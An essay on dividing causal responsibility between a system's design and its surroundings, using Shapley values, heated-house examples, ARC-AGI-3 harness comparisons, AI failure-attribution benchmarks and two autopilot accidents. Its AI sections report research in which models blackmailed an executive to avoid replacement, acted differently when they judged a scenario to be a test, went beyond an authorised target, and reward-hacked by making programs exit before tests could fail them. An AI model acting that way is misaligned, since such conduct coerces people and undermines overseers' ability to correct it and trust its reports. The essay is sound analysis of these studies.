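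The case for halving the interaction rests on three axioms, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. The shares must add up to the whole, and a participant who never adds anything must get nothing. Relabelling the participants must not change what they get. If two problems are added together, each participant's shares must add together too. The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who accepts them has to accept the shares of 2.45 and 2.35. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, showed how to derive the Shapley value without the third axiom.

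It is less clear that anyone has to accept the axiom about labels. It requires the formula to treat two causes alike if they have the same effects in every combination, even if one is the weather and the other is a heater somebody chose to save money. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, the economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey allow for such differences with *weighted* Shapley values, which divide the joint part unequally. If the heater had three times the weight of the cold, it would get 3.525 degrees of the shortfall and the cold would get 1.275. Dehez and Ferey define an acceptable judgment as a division of the damage to which no group of wrongdoers can object, and show that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. Many divisions are therefore acceptable, and a judge needs something beyond what would have happened in each combination to choose among them.

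The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the builder's first drawings included a spare electric heater that could add 5 degrees, but the builder left it out. With the spare installed, the small heater would have coped with the cold night, so the 4.7 degrees now depend on three causes together: the cold, the small heater and the missing spare. Because all three are needed, the Shapley value gives each an equal share of about 1.57 degrees. The builder's total rises from 2.35 degrees to 3.13 because we described one inadequate heating system as two decisions.

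### Counting changes

A second measure scores each cause without dividing the result into shares. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the score used earlier for the tied election in Kentucky. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed to make a cause decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6, compared with 1 in the tie. Something that isn't a cause scores 0.

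The measure needs an outcome that either happened or didn't, so let the outcome be that the room fell below 18 degrees. A mild day alone would have prevented this, and so would a large heater alone, so the cold and the small heater each score 1. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) compares this with how courts don't shorten a sentence for murder merely because there were several murderers.

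Unlike the simple test of asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway, the score can handle back-up causes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Like electricity in Sober's case of the back-up force, Suzy's throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke. Her throw can still count as a cause in a model that records which rock hit the bottle, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. Suzy then scores 1 and Billy 0. In a cruder model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, they score 1/2 each. Suzy's score in the better model also falls to 1/2 if the modeller excludes cases in which Billy throws accurately and still misses.

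Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. They acknowledge that a vote scores 1 whether it is the only one cast or part of a 100 to 99 victory, although a voter in the larger election may feel less responsible. Halpern was working on a definition based on the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

Other definitions in the same field lead to different conclusions about the house. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) describes two self-driving cars that collide because the first keeps its speed and the second slows down. Any other combination would have avoided the collision. Under one common definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it whatever the other did, so both cars are responsible. Under another, an agent is responsible if its action guaranteed the outcome whatever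 the other did, so neither car is. The house has the same pattern, since only one of the four combinations leaves the room cold. If we apply these definitions to causes that aren't agents, the cold and the small heater are both responsible under the first definition and neither is under the second.

### What each answer assumes

The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility both need a comparison case. So far this has been a mild day and a heater that can add 40 degrees, but the owner could reasonably have chosen a different one. Perhaps the only other heater in the shop could add 26 degrees, or an ordinary winter day in that town has D at −8. The next table keeps the actual night fixed (D at −10, the small heater and the room at 15 degrees) and changes only the comparison case.

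| Comparison case | Shapley share of the cold | Shapley share of the small heater | Score of the cold | Score of the small heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0, heater of 40 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 1 | 1 |
| D = 0, heater of 26 | 4.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| D = −8, heater of 40 | 1.01 | 3.71 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the alternative heater would have left the room at 16 degrees, still below 18, so the choice of heater was not a cause of the outcome. In the third row, a night at −8 with the small heater would have left the room at 17, so the cold was not a cause. The Shapley share of the cold ranges from 21 to 90 per cent of the shortfall. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence on the chosen comparison may be a strength of the approach, because disputes about responsibility are often about which model and which alternatives to use. That seems right, but it also means that the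 calculation can't end a dispute between parties who have chosen different comparisons.

Defenders of a formula can accept this and still argue that a stated convention is better than none. People who have to divide the cost of an accident will do so with or without a formula, and juries already assign percentages without one. A formula makes its users write down the comparison, the list of causes and any weights, so an opponent can see which of them determines the result. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that the weighted Shapley value matches the procedure in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law of accidents, which apportions harm first by causation and then by responsibility. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the Shapley value gives people the right incentives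 to take care, because the victim gets full compensation. On incentives, it does no better than the weaker test described earlier, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a sufficient set of conditions. The paper prefers the Shapley value partly because it satisfies a set of desirable axioms.

These are good reasons for adopting a rule, like the reasons for having everyone drive on the same side of the road, but they are not evidence that the cold really produced 2.45 of the missing degrees. This matters for attempts to derive blame from causal shares, such as the proposal in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) to base partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution. Where causes interact, anyone taking this approach must first choose a rule for measuring the contribution. Choosing it by asking who ought to be held responsible would make the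 argument circular.

Chockler and Halpern keep blame separate from their measure of causation. They define the *degree of blame* for an action as its expected causal score, given what the person believed, or should have believed, before acting. Suppose an installer fits the small heater believing there is a one-in-ten chance of a night at −10 that winter, and that any other night will be mild. The choice would score 1 on such a night and 0 on any other, so the installer's degree of blame for the cold room is 0.1. If local weather records show that such nights come every winter, and the installer should have looked at them, the degree of blame is close to 1. The heater's causal score on the actual night is the same in both cases. They do not claim to capture moral blame in full, since their definition leaves out intentions and the merits of the alternatives.

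A norm can also determine which comparison to use. If a building code required heaters in that climate to be able to add 30 degrees, the obvious comparison would be with a heater that met the code, which would have kept the room at 19.7 degrees. The installer's heater then made a difference of 4.7 degrees, a figure that doesn't require a rule for dividing the interaction. But this comparison depends on the code, which is a statement about what installers ought to do.

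Step 3 of the argument, that nobody can divide a system's behaviour between its design and its environment, is therefore too strong. People can divide the result when the causes add in a common unit, as forces on a particle do, and they can always divide it once they have agreed on a comparison and a rule. A narrower claim survives, which is that when causes interact to produce a result, even the complete causal facts don't determine a single correct division. This claim isn't specific to good design and applies equally to a cannon. For example, a maker who says that the weather caused 51 per cent of a failure and a customer who says that the heater caused 79 per cent may both have calculated correctly.

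## Which tests can tell an AI model's part from its surroundings' part?

The maker and the customer disagreed about shares, but they could agree on how the house would behave, because anyone could calculate from the equations what the temperature would have been with different weather or a different heater. Nobody has equations like that for an AI model, so finding out what it would have done with different instructions, or what a different model would have done in its place, requires an experiment.

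An experimenter can keep the environment fixed and change the mechanism, for example by giving two models the same task. An experimenter can also keep the same model and change its environment, such as by giving it the task with and without a web browser. Both tests can reveal effects that can't be seen in records of ordinary use. If a researcher set the heating in the house by tossing a coin, it would no longer follow the weather, so any consistent difference in room temperature between heads and tails would be due to the heating.

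This method works better on AI models than on houses, because an engineer can copy a model, restore the files it was working on and start it again from the same point, while nobody can repeat the same January night to retest a house. Most models choose their words partly at random, though, so two runs from the same point can end differently, and engineers have to compare rates over many runs.

A result that stays the same can also mislead. Kennaway notes that in some control systems, a lack of correlation between what an experimenter imposes and what follows suggests a causal connection. An AI agent that loses its web browser may find the same answer in a file, just as the thermostat offset the heat from the oven. To detect this compensation, the experimenter has to record what the system did as well as the outcome.

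### Changing one part at a time

The table lists five parts of an AI system that a tester can change, and what the tester can learn by changing each one while keeping the other four the same.

| What changes | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether another model would have acted differently in the same surroundings | Whether those surroundings suited one model better than the other |
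| Instructions | Whether a stated goal or prohibition altered the action | Whether another model would have responded to the same words |
| Harness | Whether the memory and other support around the model altered the result | Whether another model would have gained or lost as much |
| Tools | Whether the action depended on a particular means | Whether the model would have found another route, given time |
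| Task | Whether the behaviour is peculiar to one situation | How often such situations come up in ordinary use |

The model is part of the mechanism, and the task is part of the environment. The parts listed in the three rows between them can belong to either, depending on who built each part.

Changing one row at a time takes six sets of runs, a baseline and one for each row. This method can't reveal an interaction, such as an instruction that only one of two models follows. Finding every interaction requires testing all the combinations. With two settings per row, that means 32 sets of runs, each large enough to give a reliable rate.

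It is also easy to change two factors at once by accident. OpenAI reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. But Sol's figure comes from runs without production safeguards, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the model only if Astra also ran without them.

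### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the model headline scores of 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize published both scores on the day the model launched in September 2026.

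The games were the same under both harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

The headline scores also come from runs with different settings for reasoning effort, which governs how much the model reasons before it acts. The lower score came from runs at "max" and the higher one from runs at "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison.

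| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the harness changed the score by 35.9 points at the top setting and 80.5 at the low one. The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Going from none to max added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, partly because a model that already scores 96.7 per cent has almost nothing left to gain. Any estimate of how much reasoning effort affects Astra's score still has to specify the harness.

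Changing the model also made a large difference. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, 54.9 points below Astra's best score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. That comparison attributes the whole gap to the model, although the harness changed too.

Dividing the rise from 7.8 to 98.6 per cent between model and harness by Shapley value would require a fourth score, for Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same games. The nearest figure is in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, a different set, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept its reasoning and compacted its conversations. The harness therefore mattered for the older model too, but 38.3 can't replace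 the missing score, because Sol already scored higher on the public games before these changes. If the missing score were 25 per cent, the harness would add 17.2 points to Sol's score and 35.9 to Astra's.

OpenAI says Sol scored low because the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Sol was working in conditions it had not been trained for. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own table for Astra supports it.

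ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence ought to be able to solve the games under those conditions, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. But a shared interface can still put some models at a disadvantage if they depend more than others on what it leaves out. The higher score is more relevant to a buyer who will use OpenAI's memory features, and the lower score to one who plans to put the model into a bare harness.

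In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then another to handle combat and a third to predict moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The grid works less well here because the model made some of the tools during the test. If an experimenter deleted the route-finder, Astra might write another.

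### Did the scenario force the blackmail?

A harness can change how well a model performs, but whether the model does something harmful may depend more on its instructions and the situation someone puts it in. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied this. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair.

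The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. When both conditions were present, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The threat of replacement alone could lead to blackmail. The models did not blackmail the executive when neither condition was present.

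Critics objected that the scenario forced this result. The emails put the threat, the affair and a deadline side by side and left no milder way to prevent the replacement, so a model that continued the story in the most obvious way would write a blackmail letter. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options, because they wanted to know whether a model would cause harm rather than fail at its goal. They said they knew of no such case in real use.

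If "forced" means that any model would have done the same, the evidence is against the critics, because the rates differed between models and every model could have let the replacement go ahead. The objection is stronger if it is about operating range. By removing the milder options, the researchers tested the models under extreme conditions, as the coldest night tested the small heater. The results don't show how often ordinary use will produce such conditions.

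In the same study, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. The environment was the same throughout, so these much-quoted figures do not compare two environments. The runs differed in what the model said, which is part of its behaviour. The model may also have been more inclined to call the scenario real in runs where it was already inclined to blackmail.

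*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers created the difference themselves. They ran the same blackmail scenario on a version of Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to believe facts stated in its prompt. Without any added fact, the model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When they added that the mailbox was a live corporate account, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt they put the statement. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

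This is better evidence than the 55.1 and 6.5 per cent figures, but it concerns a narrower question. Before the researchers added the statement, the model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so the statement had very little suspicion to remove. A model that often suspects a test might still behave quite differently once it is convinced that the scenario is real.

Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. The researchers tried four goals, and only one, which ranked results above ethics, raised the rate of blackmail. The model used blackmail in 23 of 60 runs when that goal was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer usually writes), in 14 of 60 when it was in a tagged passage of the prompt, and in 11 of 60 without a goal. A deployer who wrote that goal would therefore have made blackmail more likely, although most runs with the goal still ended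 without it.

### Finding the component that failed

Some AI systems consist of several agents, each with its own role, which pass work to one another. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so the question of whether design or surroundings caused a behaviour also applies within the system. When the system gives a wrong answer, engineers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step.

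*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An error is decisive if replacing the action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. When a run contains several such errors, the paper uses the earliest. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

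But nobody carried out the replacements that the definition describes. Instead, three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened. Together they spent more than 80 hours on this, and each was unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels. They sometimes had to visit websites to find out whether an agent had missed a piece of information or the site had never contained it. In either case, the benchmark's correct answer has to be an agent, not the website.

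Newer models do much better, though not well enough to rely on. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On the shorter logs, from automatically generated systems, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4 per cent of the time. On the longer logs, from a hand-built system, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for finding the right step, at 39.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1 per cent of the time. All the scores on the longer logs are multiples of 1/28, so a single log may change a score by as much as 3.6 percentage points.

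An agent's inputs are its immediate environment, and failures are harder to trace when an investigator can't see them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that records what each agent received as well as what it produced. An AI investigator found the step that caused the failure in 30 per cent of cases with the full record, compared with 19 per cent without the inputs. Letting the investigator rerun the system raised the figure only to 33 per cent.

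Methods for locating a fault are far more accurate when researchers have planted it. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a method on labelled failures. It found the right step for 90.9 per cent of planted faults but only 27.1 per cent of the natural failures in TraceElephant. Some of this gap comes from length, since the planted failures had about 6 candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27. But a natural failure also may not have a definite location, as a planted fault does.

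Experts disagree about where natural failures begin. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one analyst may expect a system to search the web first, while another would let it start by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer.

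Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give some support to this in *DoVer*. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the official label uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 7 per cent of the uncertain cases and 53 per cent of the rest. In one disputed log, the agent in charge told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues think it would be wrong to blame either agent alone.

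Rerunning a failed system can settle part of the dispute. Ma and colleagues edited the instructions or the plan at a suspected step and let the system continue. In their main tests, this turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed attempts into successes. They also found that any of several changes could repair the same failure.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control to this method. In a simulated back office, they restore everything to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with one proposed by a diagnosing model, and let the agent carry on. They then subtract the success rate of runs in which the agent repeats its original action, to exclude recoveries that would have happened anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. Canale and Soulis note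 that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause.

Even perfect reruns may leave several candidates for the decisive error, and choosing among them requires a rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Correcting either action would have saved the result. Zhang and colleagues assign the decisive error to the first agent, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues assign it to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed to catch the error. The two groups could disagree in this way even if they agreed about the outcome of every possible rerun.

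*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses preset "responsibility-boundary principles" to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that merely passed it on. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value when steps interact. The rule about the checker is the closest to ordinary ideas of blame because it depends on a duty someone assigned to the checker. In much the same way, the comparison with a heater that met the building code depended on what installers ought to do.

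### When the environment becomes part of the mechanism

All these tests take the trained model as given. But the tasks, instructions and scoring its developer used to train it were its environment at the time. Suppose a thermostat sets its own gain during its first winter and then keeps that setting permanently. If that winter is mild, it may settle on a weak response and let the house get cold the next winter. Someone who inspects it only then will find the cause in the thermostat, because they did not see the previous year's weather produce the setting.

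In late 2025, Anthropic showed something similar in a language model, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could get full marks by cheating, for instance by making a program stop before the tests could fail it. A model that learned to cheat also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing programming tests. The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in the task description that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

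Both training runs used the same programming tasks and offered the same opportunities to cheat, and the researchers no longer showed the model the changed description when they tested it. Someone who gave the two finished models the same new task would be right to attribute any consistent difference to the model, while someone who compared the two training runs would be right to attribute it to the environment. An investigator sorting causes into mechanism and environment therefore has to say when the mechanism begins.

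Fixing a date may not be enough to separate the two. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of bad behaviour, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. If that applies to the changed description, the finished model may behave well in most surroundings and badly in those that resemble its training. The measured difference between the two models would then depend on the surroundings used in the test.

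The same question of timing applies to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The harness affected Sol's score on the day of the test, but OpenAI attributes the size of that effect to training, when the model always had its earlier reasoning available. Although an evaluator can change the harness in an afternoon, only the developer can change what the model learned to depend on.

Moving the starting date back does little to shift the cause away from the developer, because the developer chose the training tasks, the scoring and the sentence that described them. A deployer that rents the finished model had no say in any of these. It can choose the instructions and often the harness, but it may have no way of knowing what sentence appeared above the programming tasks.

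## Who was blamed when autopilots hid a danger until they failed?

Much like a deployer that rents a finished AI model, a pilot decides how to use an aircraft but depends on its maker to explain what it can handle. In two accidents, involving a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985 and an American Eagle ATR 72 in 1994, the autopilot was flying while a danger built up, and the pilots had very little time left when they took over.

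### Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was nearly ten hours into its flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, with 274 people on board. It was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet when light turbulence made its speed vary. An automatic system reduced the power of all four engines and then raised it again, but engine 4, the outermost on the right wing, did not respond. The engine stayed at low power for about a minute and a half and then went out, according to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

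With only three engines producing thrust, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, which this autopilot could not move. It could only use the wing panels that roll the aircraft, and as it did so, the captain's control wheel turned to the left. The flight recorder shows that this worked only for a time.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
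|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank corresponds to the room temperature in the heated house, and the wheel to the gas meter. For over a minute the wheel turned further and further while the bank hardly changed. Then the autopilot could turn the wheel no further, and the aircraft began to roll.

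The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, with its nose at one point 68 degrees below the horizon. The pilots saw their attitude indicators, which show bank and pitch, swing round, and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. The forces of the dive had torn large pieces off the tail, and two people had serious injuries.

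The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments properly, with his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It did not count the engine failure even as a contributing factor, because losing an engine in cruise leaves a crew plenty of time. The captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the engine's failure to respond and the moment he disconnected the autopilot. The same engine had lost power on two other flights that week, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. The captain had also learned the procedure in Boeing's training manual, which was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot, but he never used the rudder.

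The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Until about 10:14 the attitude indicator had shown nothing alarming, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which the captain did not regularly check. The report also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems and need time to take over from them. Yet the NTSB made no recommendations about the autopilot, and only urged regulators to finish a crew-training programme it had already proposed.

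### Norman's objection

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this flight in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) to argue that the automation was at fault because it gave its users too little feedback. He imagines the captain handing the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have been just as far removed from the flying, but a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further to the left would probably have said so. Norman concludes that removing the captain from the controls was not enough to cause the trouble, since people safely hand tasks to each other all the time. The autopilot could take over the flying, but it had no way to alert the crew that the work was getting harder.

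The NTSB compares the flight with one that had the same autopilot but a captain who flew by hand from the start, while Norman compares it with one that had the same captain but an autopilot that reported its difficulties. Either change might well have prevented the dive, just as either a mild day or a larger heater would have kept the living room warm. The choice of comparison still matters for prevention, because an airline can tell its pilots to pay more attention, but only a manufacturer can change an autopilot.

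Some evidence counts against Norman. For the last 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right, and it was directly beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at. More information of the same kind might have gone unnoticed too. But the timing supports Norman, because the autopilot reached its limit while the aircraft was still almost level, 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. A warning then, if the captain had noticed it, would have given him over a minute to use the rudder.

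### Flight 4184

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184 was due to fly from Indianapolis to Chicago in 45 minutes. Air traffic controllers kept the aircraft, a twin-engined ATR 72 turboprop, circling at 10,000 feet. The pilots extended the wing flaps by 15 degrees, which levelled the sloping cabin floor. For the next 24 minutes, the aircraft flew in and out of freezing drizzle.

The front edge of each wing had a de-icing boot, a rubber strip that inflates to crack off ice. But large drops of water freeze further back than small ones. *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, an account of the accident by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the boots removed part of the ice and left a ridge behind them. The ridge was just in front of the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft.

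When the controllers cleared the flight to descend, the pilots retracted the flaps. The wing then met the air at a steeper angle, the airflow broke away behind the ridge, and the air forced the ailerons over. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right. It began to recover, then rolled again. Eighteen seconds after the ailerons first moved, it was below 5,000 feet with its nose 73 degrees down. All 68 people on board died.

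It is less clear in this case that the autopilot hid the danger. The NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002) noted no significant loss of performance while the aircraft was circling, and described nothing like the slowly turning wheel of Flight 006. The FAA later banned autopilot use in severe icing on 27 aircraft models, including the ATR 72, because the autopilot might mask changes that pilots would otherwise feel through the controls. The ban was a precaution and did not establish that the autopilot had masked such changes on this flight.

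The boots are a better example of compensation removing a warning. The NTSB thought the crew would probably have left the area if they had been able to see the ridge, or if ice had built up on the front edges of the wings. The boots kept those edges clear, so they may have removed the sign that would have saved the aircraft. The pilots mentioned ice twice in the last nine minutes, but the NTSB believed they had no reason to think it was more than the equipment could handle.

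### Two accounts and a revision

The NTSB and the French accident investigators, the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents (BEA), agreed about the ridge and the ailerons but not about whom to blame. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) said the crash happened because the manufacturer, ATR, had not told airlines enough about the known effects of freezing rain, and because the French regulator's oversight was poor and it had not passed on what it knew. The BEA called this one-sided in comments that the NTSB published as a second volume. It said the flight crew lost control after a long period in freezing drizzle "well beyond the aircraft's certification envelope", the range of icing conditions in which the manufacturer had shown the aircraft could fly safely.

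| | In the probable cause | Among the contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 1996 | ATR, French regulator | FAA |
| BEA, 1996 | Flight crew, icing beyond the certified range | Flight crew, ATR, regulators, investigators, air traffic control |
| NTSB, 2002 | Icing beyond the certified range, an aircraft "susceptible" to the loss of control, a crew "unable to recover" | French regulator, FAA, ATR |

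The French blamed the crew because they were chatting about other matters, the captain had left the cockpit for about five minutes to use the lavatory, and they were circling with the flaps at 15 degrees, which the manuals did not provide for. The NTSB replied that both pilots were in their seats when the aircraft rolled, and that the manuals contained no warning against using the flaps. ATR had itself advised pilots, in a 1992 brochure, to extend the flaps if they entered freezing rain. ATR also argued that the crew could have recovered, because pilots had done so in tests after the accident. The NTSB held that an average airline pilot, with no warning and no training for such a roll, could not have.

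The case against ATR depended on what it could have foreseen. Between 1988 and early 1994, the similar but smaller ATR 42 had rolled suddenly in icing conditions five times. The NTSB found that in all five cases the ailerons had moved by themselves before the aircraft reached the angle at which its stall protection would have activated. ATR and the French regulator answered that these were ordinary stalls, in which the wing lost lift first and the ailerons moved afterwards. On Flight 4184 the ailerons had moved first, at a much lower angle, and ATR and the regulator said nobody had known this could happen.

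They petitioned the NTSB to change its findings, and in 2002 it partly agreed. The NTSB had originally found that ATR "recognized the reason" for the ailerons' earlier behaviour and so had enough basis to modify the aircraft or warn pilots. It now found only that investigating further "would have been prudent" for ATR. It also deleted its statements that failures by ATR and the French regulator "led directly to this accident", and moved both from the probable cause to the contributing factors.

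Nobody had disputed how the ice brought the aircraft down. The NTSB had mainly changed its judgement of how much the earlier incidents had revealed, and it revised its list of probable causes accordingly. That list therefore included a view of what ATR ought to have done.

The parties' positions in the dispute fit their interests better than their nationalities. The American FAA supported the French regulator's petition, while the airline and the pilots' union supported the NTSB, whose original report had criticised the FAA and largely cleared the pilots. The NTSB also had its own record to defend. The BEA pointed out that the NTSB had led the investigation of the first of the five incidents, at Mosinee, Wisconsin, and had made no recommendations.

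### A promise about the weather

Certification covers an aircraft's safety only within certain environmental conditions. To get approval for flight in icing, a manufacturer had to show that its airliner could fly safely in a range of conditions set out in US regulations, which specify drop size, the amount of water in the air, temperature and cloud extent. According to the FAA, the range was meant to cover 99 per cent of icing encounters. An airline whose aircraft met icing a thousand times in a winter should therefore expect about ten encounters outside it.

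ATR had kept this promise. The NTSB found that the aircraft met the regulations. It also found that some of the drops that day were as large as 2,000 microns (2 millimetres) across, whereas designers typically use drops of 40 microns to decide how far back the ice protection should reach. ATR asked the NTSB to add that the aircraft had flown in conditions "for which no airplane is certified". The NTSB agreed to say that the drops exceeded the certified range, but did not include ATR's wording.

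ATR would have had a good defence if responsibility depended only on the operating range, but the pilots had no reliable way of knowing that they had left it. A review by US and French officials after the accident acknowledged that pilots had "limited means" of telling when icing was worse than the aircraft was certified for. ATR's brochure described some signs of freezing rain, such as unusually shiny ice, but investigators saw none of them when they later flew an ATR 72 behind a tanker that sprayed it with freezing drizzle. According to the FAA, pilots also widely believed that an aircraft approved for icing could fly safely in any icing.

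A limit protects people only if they can tell when they are about to cross it. Simon observed that a mechanism's inner workings become visible once it can no longer adapt, but by then Flight 4184 was rolling. The autopilot on Flight 006 had a similar defect. Its design limited it to about 22 degrees, but the captain had no obvious sign that it had reached that limit. A maker that blames conditions outside the promised range has a much better case if it also gave users a way to recognise those conditions.

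Regulators eventually required something like this. The FAA first made operators of the ATR fit larger de-icing boots. In 2015 it adopted a rule for aircraft that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have controls without hydraulic power. The manufacturer must show either that the aircraft can fly safely in large freezing drops or that the crew can detect conditions the aircraft cannot handle and leave them safely.

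### The moral crumple zone

Under international rules, investigators work to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Readers still tend to treat a report's "probable cause" as a verdict. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that such verdicts often fall on the wrong party. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had only limited control over what it did.

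Elish's evidence comes from case studies, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. The operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the systems that had left people to cope with a confusing situation at short notice.

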